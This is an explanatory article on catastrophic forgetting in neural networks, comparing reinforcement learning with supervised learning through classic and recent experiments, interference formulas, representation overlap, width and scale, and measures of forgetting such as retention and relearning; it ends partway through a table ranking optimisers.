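# Catastrophic forgetting in reinforcement learning compared with supervised learning

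## What catastrophic forgetting is, and what is being compared

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on new data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, calling it catastrophic interference, after teaching a small network to add. They first trained the network on the seventeen "ones" sums (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9) until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the seventeen "twos" sums and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was zero. The network was still practising 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets, but even its answers to those were badly wrong in the first trials.

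Researchers had expected some loss, since new learning alters the same weights that hold the old, but the loss was larger than they expected and larger than in people. In a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. They lost the first list gradually, and could still recall more than half of it once their learning of the second had levelled off. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on the same kind of task, and it lost practically the whole first list before it got one item of the second right. They tried changing the number of internal units, changing the learning rate, overtraining on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these reduced the forgetting enough. Yet the same network learned both lists without difficulty when they trained it on the two together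 instead of one after the other.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that were trained on items one after another and then tested on their memory of them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More learning also did not steadily improve their ability to distinguish studied items from unfamiliar ones, and sometimes made it worse. None of the variants Ratcliff tried solved these problems, including one with memory learned in advance and one with added context.

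The contrast with people has limits, because people do not always forget gradually. They forget lists of words gradually, but *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* describes subjects who showed catastrophic interference when learning movements under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others.

### What one update does to the rest of the network

A network's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output, and different inputs share many of them. Training changes the weights in small gradient steps. For one example, or a small batch, the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

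new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Nothing in this rule protects the examples outside the batch.

A small example network has two weights, both 0.5, and its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Input A is (1, 1) and its correct output is 1, which the network already gives. Input B is (1, 0) and its correct output is 0, but the network gives 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.4, one training step on B lowers the first weight to 0.3. This improves B's output to 0.3 but also lowers A's output from 1 to 0.8, even though the step used only B. Further steps on B push the first weight towards 0 and A's output towards 0.5.

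The network can fit both A and B exactly, with a first weight of 0 and a second weight of 1. Training on B alone cannot reach these weights, because B's second input is zero and so the second weight never changes. Alternating between A and B gradually converges on them. This kind of forgetting therefore does not necessarily mean that the network is too small.

Interference is the harm that one update does to a network's output on other inputs. Liu, Yao and White, in *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Interference in Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, measure it as the change in the loss on one example after a gradient step on another. In the little network above, the step on B raised the loss on A from 0 to 0.02. The change can also be negative, meaning that a step on one example improves the output on another, and no network could generalise without this effect. How two inputs affect each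 other depends on their representation overlap, the degree to which they activate the same internal units. Forgetting is the accumulated effect of interference over many updates, but interference does not always accumulate. If a step on A soon follows the step on B, the damage is slight and brief.

### Where the data come from

Supervised learning starts from a fixed dataset in which every example is labeled with the right answer, such as a photograph labeled "cat". The training program shuffles the examples and draws small batches at random, so each batch is a fair sample of the whole. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a section of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the gradient from such a batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the entire dataset. On average, then, a few examples give the same update as all of them would. The textbook's example is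 an image classifier that trains on 1.28 million pictures in batches of 256. It trains on every picture 90 times, which takes 450,000 updates.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, but nobody gives it the right answers. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated ant-like robot that has to move forwards quickly and efficiently. At each time step the agent is in a state, which here is roughly the position and motion of the robot's body. It chooses an action, the torques at eight joints, and receives a reward that depends on the distance covered and the effort spent. An episode is a run of up to 1,000 steps from a standard starting state, and it ends early if the ant jumps too high.

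The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. Many algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the future reward to be expected from a state or an action. It normally discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

value of a state = expected (next reward + γ × the reward after it + γ² × the one after that + …)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.729 to the value. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy, the value function, or both are neural networks, which learn by gradient steps as a classifier does.

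The usual argument that forgetting is worse in reinforcement learning has three parts. Successive observations are correlated, because each state depends on the one before. The agent's policy changes as it learns, which changes the states it visits. Most algorithms also bootstrap, meaning they train a value estimate towards a target that includes the network's own estimate of the next state, so the target for a given state keeps changing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the conventional wisdom and attribute all of it to data and targets that are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. People often add rare rewards as a fourth reason, because when informative moments are rare, long stretches of other experience can overwrite what the agent learned from them.

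Liu, Yao and White warn that errors from interference can also cascade. Once interference has corrupted one value estimate, bootstrapping can carry the error into the targets for others. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is hard to verify in complex settings because there is no established way to measure interference while an agent learns.

### Two problems that resemble forgetting

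A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting, which concerns poor performance on old examples. They trained image classifiers on a long series of two-class problems, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses, and tested each network only on the problem it had just been trained on. Accuracy reached as much as 88% on early problems, but by the 2,000th it had fallen to about the level of a simple linear network, or below it. Forgetting cannot explain this decline, because the networks were not tested on old problems.

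Forgetting and loss of plasticity are much easier to confuse in an agent than in a classifier. In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the ant's task stayed the same throughout. Its average reward under a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Dohare and colleagues attributed the collapse to lost plasticity because most of the network's units had gone dormant, as they had in the classifiers, and an algorithm that keeps reinitialising a few little-used units did better. From the reward curve alone, the collapse could easily be mistaken for the ant forgetting how to walk. A falling score on an unchanged task is therefore weak evidence of forgetting unless other evidence rules out lost plasticity.

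Loss of plasticity can also occur in supervised training without an abrupt change of task. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports it in GPT-style models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings), which were tested on how well they could still learn Vietnamese, a language held out for that purpose. The loss appeared even when the mixture of training languages stayed constant, and it began later in larger models.

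The other confusion is treating the gap between sequential and shuffled training as the measure of forgetting. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets at random into four chunks, which differed only by chance, and trained a network on one after another. They saved a copy of the network at every stage and evaluated the features of all the copies together, so that nothing the network had learned could be lost. Training on all the data seen so far still did consistently better. They attribute the remaining gap to co-observation, meaning that some patterns are easier to find when the examples that reveal them are available together.

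A smaller experiment of theirs shows how that might work. The first task was to sort clean images of digits into odd and even, the second was to sort noisy images into small and large, and the test was to sort noisy images into odd and even. The saved copies did better than plain sequential training, and that difference is due to forgetting. Joint training did better than the saved copies, even though these had kept everything from both tasks. The copies only approximate one network with a perfect memory, but the result is reason enough not to attribute the whole gap between joint and sequential training to forgetting.

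### Three meanings of "harder"

The claim that forgetting is a harder problem in reinforcement learning can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim that forgetting is worse in reinforcement learning may mean that a single gradient step on an agent's experience harms the network's other outputs more than a single step on a labelled example would. The usual argument, which points to correlated observations and a changing policy, gives this little support, because these affect the order of the examples but not how the step is calculated for any one of them. Bootstrapping is a stronger reason, because it can make the target itself wrong.

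A more modest claim is that damage occurs in ordinary training, with no change of task. A classifier trained on shuffled data won't forget much unless somebody switches the dataset, but an agent may shift its own training data as its behavior changes. As the ant learns to run, it will meet fewer of the states in which it used to stumble, and updates for other states can then distort its estimates for those. Liu, Yao and White looked for this in cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Performance began to oscillate when their measure of interference rose, and dropped when the measure rose sharply. They showed this in example runs and describe the evidence as qualitative, so it makes the claim credible but doesn't show how common the problem is.

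The strongest claim is that forgetting persists even when the data are reshuffled. Agents can keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and train on random batches from it, which provides much of the benefit that shuffling gives a classifier. In the cart-pole experiment, Liu, Yao and White deliberately limited the buffer to 100 items because they wanted interference to occur and thought a sufficiently large buffer might prevent it. If a larger buffer does prevent forgetting, reinforcement learning is harder mainly because the data must be stored and reused. A larger buffer would not be enough if forgetting persists because the targets still change, or because the buffer holds only what past policies happened to visit.

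All three claims need a fair comparison, and comparing reinforcement learning with shuffled supervised training makes them look stronger. McCloskey and Cohen's adding network was supervised, with a correct total for every sum, yet it forgot nearly everything in ten trials because the sums came in two blocks. The closest counterpart with an agent is a small test by Liu and colleagues, who built two grid-shaped rooms in which the best routes run in opposite directions. Their agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest value. It received its position and the room number, so it could always tell the rooms apart. A third of the way through training, they moved it from room one to room two, and its performance in room one collapsed. A simpler agent with entirely separate features for the two rooms kept its performance in room one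 after the same move.

This repeats the addition experiment with rewards in place of labels. It shows that an agent's network can forget as a classifier's does when the task changes, but it cannot show that rewards made the forgetting worse. Many supposed comparisons between reinforcement and supervised learning actually compare data that keeps returning to old material with data that does not. When both methods fine-tune the same pretrained language model, supervised learning often causes more forgetting.

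## Overlapping representations: how learning one thing changes another

Whether an error comes from a label or a reward, correcting it changes the answers to other inputs only through weights they share. The effect is easiest to calculate in a network where only the last layer learns. The earlier layers turn each input x into a fixed list of numbers φ(x), its features, and the output is the inner product of these features with the weights w. (To take an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.)

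f(x) = w·φ(x)

Suppose the output for an input x₁ is too low by δ. With half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step of size α adds αδφ(x₁) to the weights, so each weight moves in proportion to the activity of its feature in x₁. The features of any other input x₂ stay the same, and its output changes by

change in f(x₂) = αδ φ(x₁)·φ(x₂)

If φ(x₁) = (1, 1, 0) and φ(x₂) = (0, 1, 1), a step on x₁ with a step size of 0.5 and an error of 1 adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the weights. This raises the output for x₁ by 1, which corrects it fully. It also raises the output for x₂ by 0.5 because the two inputs share the middle feature, even though the step did not use x₂. With one-hot features, where each input has a single active feature of its own, the inner product is zero and the output for x₂ does not change.

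That 0.5 increase can help or harm x₂, depending on the error in its output beforehand. If the output was also too low by 1, its error halves and its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If it was exactly right, its loss rises from 0 to 0.125, and if it was too high by 1, its loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125.

Adding (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) to the weights instead would have avoided the side effect, raising the output for x₁ by 1 while leaving the output for x₂ unchanged. Plain gradient descent does not find this change because it computes the update from x₁ alone. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a method that also takes earlier inputs into account. It stores the main directions of the representations from earlier tasks and keeps later weight changes orthogonal to them, so that each layer responds to the old inputs as before.

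### From fixed features to deep networks

In a deep network every layer learns, so the features change too. The gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to each weight in the network, then replaces φ(x). For small steps, the output for x₂ changes by about αδ times the inner product of the output gradients at the two inputs. In the linear case the output gradient is φ(x), which gives the earlier formula.

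To tell help from harm, one has to compare the gradients of the two losses, g₁ and g₂. A small step on x₁ changes the loss on x₂ as follows:

change in loss on x₂ ≈ −α g₁·g₂

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) derives this from a first-order expansion of the loss. The inner product g₁·g₂ is the gradient alignment of the two examples. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call it transfer when it is positive and interference when it is negative. In the linear network, the alignment equals δ₁δ₂ φ(x₁)·φ(x₂), the product of the two errors and the overlap. When the overlap is positive, learning one input reduces the error on the other if their errors have the same sign and increases it if the signs are opposite.

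This approximation misses the start of forgetting. If the network already answers x₂ perfectly, δ₂ is zero and so is the alignment, yet in the worked example the loss on x₂ still rose by 0.125. The approximation omits terms that depend on the square of the step size, and those terms account for the first rise in loss on a well-learned answer. After that step, x₂ has an error of its own, and the alignment is negative for further steps in the same direction. An alignment of zero measured just after a network has mastered a task therefore doesn't show that the network will retain it.

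Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that if a network with fixed features has fitted an old task perfectly, the loss it later gains on that task is exactly half the average squared change in its outputs on the old data. The 0.125 above is half of 0.5 squared. On 160 random pairs of tasks, the predicted and measured increases in loss agreed to the limits of computer arithmetic. In a network with one hidden layer, where the features could change, the correlation between prediction and measurement was still above 0.9999. It fell to about 0.4 in deeper networks, so the fixed-feature formula is a poor guide to how much a deep network will forget.

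In a deep network, how much learning from one input changes the output for another depends on the overlap between their backward signals as well as between their hidden activations. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, break the inner product of the output gradients for two inputs into a sum over layers. Each layer's term is the overlap between the activations entering it multiplied by the overlap between the signals returned to it by backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients from the output back towards the input. Two inputs can therefore activate the same units but interfere little through that layer if their backward signals are nearly orthogonal.

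Training on one input can also change the output for another that has no features in common with it, if both feed the same hidden unit. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both feed one hidden unit, and all three weights are 1, so that both outputs are 1. Training the second input towards 0 with a step size of 0.25 lowers its own weight and the shared output weight to 0.75. The output for the first input then falls from 1 to 0.75, although a purely linear model would have left it unchanged. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, use a pair of tasks of this kind to show that capacity cannot fully explain forgetting. Their two-layer linear network can represent the same functions as the one-layer version, but only the two-layer network forgets. *Distal Interference* (2024) treats interference between distant inputs as a separate cause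 of catastrophic forgetting, and finds it most troublesome when their representations overlap heavily.

These formulas hold whatever the source of the error. With the same weights, two inputs have the same output gradients whether the network is learning from labels or from rewards. Overlap is therefore necessary for forgetting in both kinds of learning, but overlap alone cannot explain why one would forget more. The difference has to come from the errors, the order in which inputs arrive, or the representations that each kind of training produces.

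### When sharing helps

The same side effect is useful when it lets a network generalise, for example from one photograph of a cat to others. Riemer and colleagues describe a trade-off in which sharing more weights between examples increases the potential for transfer, while sharing fewer reduces the potential for interference. They add that the trade-off also applies to future learning. A network that protects its old knowledge by sharing few weights has less to build on when it learns the next task.

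Overlap does lasting damage only when the tasks also require conflicting outputs. If two inputs have identical features but one should give 0 and the other 1, the best possible output is 0.5 for both, whatever the training schedule. If the features differ at all, as (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) do, some set of weights produces both correct answers, and the forgetting comes from how the network was trained. The agent could likewise tell the two grid-shaped rooms apart, so a suitable network could have represented both routes.

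Störk analyzes this for whole tasks with fixed features. Tasks that use orthogonal directions in feature space can be learned in sequence without interfering with each other. When tasks share a direction but conflict along it, some loss is unavoidable, and the training method only determines which task incurs it. In one such experiment, plain gradient descent raised the loss on the old task by 13.94. A method that protected the old task kept that task's loss at practically zero but left the same 13.94 on the new one. When tasks were similar enough, sharing directions worked better than keeping the tasks separate, because each had limited data and the other's data helped.

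### French's experiments with overlap

Robert French tested the role of overlap directly. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlapping representations in the hidden layer, the units between input and output. To measure the overlap of two representations, French took the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaged these over all the units. For the four-unit representations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), this gives

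(0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3

French then tried to reduce the overlap with "activation sharpening", which slightly raises the activation of the few most active hidden units for each input and lowers that of all the others. With French's sharpening factor of 0.2, an activation of 0.5 rises to 0.6 in a selected unit and falls to 0.4 in any other. The program treats the difference between the old and sharpened activations as an error and adjusts the weights below the hidden layer to reduce it. Ordinary training then continues. Over many repetitions, the network develops sparse representations, in which a few units are highly active and the rest are nearly inactive. Since gradient descent barely changes the weights leading out of a nearly inactive unit, a new item should disturb mainly the old items that use the same active units.

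The test network had eight inputs, eight hidden units and eight outputs. It learned eleven associations and then one new one, after which French tested it on one of the original eleven. It did very badly at first, and French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn the item. The ordinary network took an average of 330 cycles over twenty runs. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81, and sharpening two reduced it to 58. Sharpening three units took 175 cycles, and sharpening four and five took 326 and 346, about as many as without sharpening. Measured overlap fell and rose in much the same way.

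The best result, at two units, agrees with French's proposed rule of sharpening the fewest units that still allow a distinct code for every input. Eight units allow only eight codes when one is active, which is too few for eleven associations, but 28 when two are active. The experiment is good evidence that reducing overlap can reduce forgetting, but it is very small and covers only one kind of task.

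A lookup table never forgets because it stores each item separately, with no overlap, but it also cannot generalise to items it has not stored. French recognised this problem from the outset and therefore recommended partly overlapping representations, expecting that the network would still lose some of its ability to generalise.

*Dynamically constraining connectionist networks to produce distributed, orthogonal representations* (French, 1994) ran a larger test of sparse codes, using the 1984 voting records of the US Congress. An ordinary network with sixteen inputs, ten hidden units and one output learned to identify the party of fifty members from their votes. It then learned ten invented "mavericks", who voted with one party on six key issues but belonged to the other, and completely forgot the original fifty. Networks with very sparse codes took longer to relearn the fifty than the ordinary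 network did. Relearning time came back down to the ordinary level only when French sharpened four of the ten hidden units.

French gives two reasons. First, very sparse codes leave the hidden layer with few distinct patterns. Ten units with one active at a time can represent only ten things. Second, although the average overlap between the representations of Democrats and Republicans was low, all of it fell on the same few units. When the weights of those units changed, hardly any other active units could compensate.

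The linear formula suggests why French's measure was misleading here. Interference depends on the inner product, and a fair way to compare codes is the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. If two inputs both activate the same two units out of ten, French's measure gives 0.2 because it averages in the eight inactive units, but the cosine is 1 and the network cannot distinguish the inputs. In the four-unit example, where the measured overlap was 0.3, the cosine is 0.99.

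French's 1994 remedy, context biasing, separates hidden representations instead of making them sparse. It uses all the units and pushes the representations of consecutive items further apart the more their correct outputs differ. On the voting data, this cut relearning time by more than half. The method fits what French reports in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, a summary of a 1993 workshop, which is that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with a large output error. The linear formula multiplies these same two quantities.

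Researchers still disagreed about whether reducing overlap must worsen generalisation. At the same workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky reported simulations in which activation sharpening did not harm generalisation, but methods that narrowed the range of inputs each hidden unit responds to did. French replied in 1994 that sharpened networks lose the ability to distinguish some patterns, even if their overall level of output looks normal. The effect on generalisation therefore seems to depend on how a method reduces overlap, and these experiments do not establish a fixed trade-off between forgetting and generalisation.

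### Does high dimension make representations orthogonal?

Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes models of reasoning that rely on this property, with some residual "cross-talk" between the stored items. A common argument holds that the same property makes interference unlikely in modern networks, which have thousands of units in a layer, but this assumes that hidden activations behave like random directions, and they often do not.

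If two vectors each contain d random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability, their inner product is also a sum of d random signs, so it averages zero and typically has a size of about √d. Each vector has length √d, so dividing by both lengths gives a cosine of about 1/√d, or roughly 0.03 with 1,000 units.

The cosine is so small because the positive and negative products cancel. Many hidden units produce only zero or positive values, so their products cannot cancel. If activations are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average product of two of them is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3. The cosine is therefore close to 0.75, and it gets closer as units are added. In general, when units are independent and follow the same distribution, the cosine approaches the square of the mean activation divided by the mean of the squared activation.

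| Independent activations | Cosine in high dimension |
|---|---|
| Random signs, +1 or −1 | near 0, typically 1/√d |
| Bell-curve values with negatives set to 0 | 0.32 |
| 0 or 1, with half the units active | 0.5 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 or 1, with a fraction k of the units active | k |

When two representations have the same length, a step that corrects the output for one by δ moves the output for the other by δ times their cosine. With uniform activations, three quarters of every correction spills over to an unrelated input. The spillover partly cancels when successive errors have mixed signs and accumulates when they all have the same sign. Binary codes with 5% of units active have a cosine of only 0.05, which is the main argument for using sparse representations to reduce interference, in agents as well as classifiers. Centring the values also reduces interference. Lewandowsky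 found a substantial reduction after changing a network's inputs from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, which lowers the expected cosine from 0.5 to 0 for codes with half their entries on.

Even when the cosines between representations are small, their effects add up over many updates. If each of m unrelated updates shifts an old output by about δ/√d in a random direction, where δ is the size of the error being corrected and d is the number of units, the total shift grows to about δ√(m/d). With 1,000 units, after 1,000 updates the total shift is as large as the errors being corrected, so adding units delays this kind of forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

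Trained networks also tend to use all the representational space they have. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that an n-dimensional space holds only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. It hypothesizes that networks use these nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition and causes some interference between features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies this idea to forgetting and argues that features stored this way must compete for limited capacity.

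In an experiment with artificial data, greater overlap did not always lead to greater loss. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, generated data from known features and trained an encoder with fewer dimensions than each task had features. When each example contained fewer features, the encoder gave them directions that overlapped more, since features that rarely appear together rarely interfere. Sparsity in the data thus increased overlap in the network, whereas sharpening the hidden units is meant to reduce it. The features that faded most were weakly represented and heavily overlapped, while strongly represented ones held up even with considerable overlap. Fading here means that a feature's internal representation weakened, which does not necessarily lead to wrong answers. The networks also rehearsed stored examples throughout.

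### What structure and pretraining change

McCloskey and Cohen's adding network began untrained, as did most of the networks in the early experiments, and this may have exaggerated forgetting. At the 1993 workshop, Phil Hetherington reported that forgetting, measured by relearning time, virtually disappeared when a network had first trained on a large body of items similar to those it would later learn in sequence. The earlier knowledge led the network to encode new items with less overlap than an untrained network would have given them. The earlier training must be relevant, so that new items fit regularities the network has already learned.

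Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, study factored representations, in which a network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. Their simplest example is the V-shaped function |x|. They built one network by hand so that a single slope served both sides of the V, and trained others by gradient descent to produce the same curve. They then fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, moving the slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and back twenty times. The hand-built network still gave nearly the right answers for negative inputs, while the trained ones drifted much further from the original curve.

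Overlap between the two sides of the V protected the hand-built network from forgetting. A change on the right also changed the left, which was correct because the V is symmetric. When Lehman and Stanley trained on a saw-tooth curve instead, which breaks the symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than the ordinary ones. Large jumps in slope also damaged it. The same pattern appeared in picture-drawing networks that people had bred by choosing the images they liked. These networks kept a skull intact through repeated training that opened and closed its mouth, but not through training that painted an X on one side of it.

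The test counted a network as remembering if the original output came back, and the rest of the output could change while the mouth was open or the slope was shallow. Keeping an old answer constant while learning a new one is harder. The factored networks were also designed by hand or bred by people, so the experiments show that such representations can resist forgetting, but not how ordinary training would produce them. Lehman and Stanley did reduce forgetting somewhat by training fresh networks to imitate the internal distances of a factored one.

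They also added spare neurons to the picture-drawing networks. This increased forgetting in every task, and adding more neurons increased it further. Their explanation is that fine-tuning used the spare neurons to build new features that did not use the existing structure. Extra capacity therefore does not automatically protect old knowledge.

### Width and scale

Widening a network, meaning adding units to each layer, has nonetheless reduced forgetting in several experiments. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained networks on five versions of a set of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last. By the end, accuracy on the first version had dropped by 62 percentage points in networks with 32 units per layer and by 48 in those with 2,048. On a series of twenty small image-classification tasks, making the network eight times as wide reduced the drop in accuracy on the first task from 42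 points to 31. The wider networks also learned new tasks at least as well, so they did not forget less merely because they learned less. The gradients of different tasks were closer to orthogonal in the wider networks, as the theory suggests. Adding more layers did not reduce forgetting and sometimes increased it.

Other papers found less benefit from width, or none. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that width made almost no difference to forgetting in three standard types of image network, across a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that forgetting fell with width at first but changed much less beyond about 2,000 units. On one dataset of house numbers, forgetting rose with width in networks of two and three layers.

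Graldi and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflict. Wide networks can learn in a "lazy" way, where each weight moves so little that the internal features barely change, or "richly", where the features change substantially. They varied this independently of width by changing how the network's output and learning rate scale with its size. In the lazy range, wider networks forgot less. Once feature change passed a threshold, forgetting rose sharply and extra width no longer helped. Longer training pushes a network out of the lazy range, which may be why the earlier studies disagree. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five passes through each task's data, while the experiments that found no effect of width used thirty.

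A lazy network, which hardly changes its features, also learns each new task less well. Final accuracy was highest at an intermediate setting, well towards the lazy end, and feature learning helped more when the tasks were more similar. When each task had many classes, the first task worked like pretraining because later tasks could reuse its features. Those features then barely changed, and greater width again reduced forgetting.

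Language models give the clearest evidence that scale matters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted a rare artificial task, comparing pairs of symbols according to a hidden order. When they inserted 100 examples every 100 batches, larger models retained more of the task between appearances, while small models tended to lose what they had just learned. Spacing the same number of examples further apart made the task harder to learn.

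Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the rare task, in the neurons most involved in that task. It averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters, varying widely from batch to batch, and was practically zero in a model with one billion. A positive cosine should help the rare task on any single step, but they regard the small model's values as chance collisions. Their theory adds another reason, unrelated to orthogonality, why a large model protects the rare task. It has room to learn the common tasks thoroughly, after which its errors on them are small and cause only small updates. In the linear formula this is a smaller δ, which protects the rare task even where representations overlap.

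Andrew Lampinen, one of their co-authors, argues in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that researchers studying forgetting focused for too long on small networks. Large language models go through several stages of training on very different data, including reinforcement learning, and Lampinen points out that this would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. Lampinen thinks scale and pretraining have greatly reduced interference but not eliminated it. However, the width experiments and the measurements by Huang and colleagues all come from training on images or text, and none involved an agent that starts from random weights and gathers its own data.

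## How forgetting is measured, and why comparison is difficult

McCloskey and Cohen counted how many sums their network still got right, while French counted how many training cycles a network needed to relearn an old item. A network can fail every old question yet relearn the answers in a few steps, so it can appear to have forgotten everything by the first measure and very little by the second. Forgetting is even harder to measure in an agent learning a single task, because there is often no point where the old material ends and the new begins.

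### Four measures and what they miss

Retention is performance on an old task after training on a new one. In the simplest version, researchers train a network to mastery on one task, then on a second, and then test it on the first. The drop in performance can be absolute or relative, and Graldi and colleagues define both. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on one task and from 50% to 20% on another, the absolute drop is 30 points for both, but the relative drop is one third for the first task and three fifths for the second.

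Accuracy is also a coarse measure of forgetting. With two classes, the probability a network assigns to the correct label can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing accuracy, but a further fall to 0.45 makes the answer wrong. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes six continuous measures based on the network's output probabilities. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network has lost the knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites language models that recover lost abilities after a different prompt or a few old examples. It distinguishes a loss of access, which affects all the old facts together, from a slower erosion of individual facts.

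Relearning measures how much faster a network masters a task the second time than the first. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, introduced this measure for neural networks and found that it made the forgetting in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments look less severe. The result depends on how often the network has practised. Ashley (2020), in *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network alternately on two pairs of handwritten digits, and the first pair took 117 steps to master, then 49, 27 and 21. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports similar savings in relearning over a longer series of tasks. In that study, the second task severely disrupted the first, but later tasks did not severely disrupt those before them, so an experiment with only two tasks may exaggerate forgetting.

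Both measures need separate tasks and a definition of mastery. Activation overlap and pairwise interference need neither, so researchers can track them while a network learns a single task. Activation overlap, in its current form, multiplies each hidden unit's activations for two inputs and averages the products across units. It doesn't include the errors on those inputs, so it cannot show whether learning from one input helps or harms performance on the other. It also depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the overlap, even though the inputs still share the same units.

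Pairwise interference is the change in error on one example after an update on another, as in the earlier two-weight network. It is negative when the update helps. The measure covers only one update, so it cannot show whether later updates will repair the damage or add to it. Researchers usually average it over many pairs of examples, which can hide serious harm to a few examples.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

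*Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) compared these measures by using them to rank four optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses only the current gradient for each step. Momentum carries over part of earlier steps, RMSProp scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and Adam combines the two.

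Two of the four tests were supervised. In one, a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units learned to tell handwritten ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then went through both pairs again. It saw the pictures one at a time, without repeats, and moved to the next pair once its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five steps. The other test followed the same procedure with pictures of clothes.

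The reinforcement-learning tests were Mountain Car, in which a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and Acrobot, in which a jointed pendulum swings itself upwards. A fixed rule chose the actions, and the network learned only to predict the value of each state, which in these tests depended on the number of steps left in the episode. Because the task did not change, only activation overlap and pairwise interference could be measured. Ashley and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each optimiser and test, then ran each combination with 500 random seeds.

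On the digits, RMSProp retained the most. After it had learned threes and fours, its accuracy on ones and twos was 26%, compared with 8% for SGD and about 2% for Adam and momentum. SGD sped up the most on relearning. Its first round on ones and twos took, on average, 3.4 times as many steps as its second, compared with 1.8 times for RMSProp. For Adam the ratio was 0.67, so the second round took longer than the first.

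In the full rankings below, 1 means the least forgetting and an equals sign marks a tie. The rankings omit retention on the clothes because it was below 0.1% for every optimiser.

| Measure and test | SGD | Momentum | RMSProp | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, digits | 2 | 3= | 1 | 3= |
| Relearning, digits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Relearning, clothes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Activation overlap, digits | 1= | 1= | 3 | 4 |
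| Activation overlap, clothes | 1= | 1= | 3= | 3= |
| Activation overlap, Mountain Car | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Activation overlap, Acrobot | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairwise interference, digits | 1 | 3= | 2 | 3= |
| Pairwise interference, clothes | 1= | 3= | 1= | 3= |
| Pairwise interference, Mountain Car | 4 | 1= | 3 | 1= |
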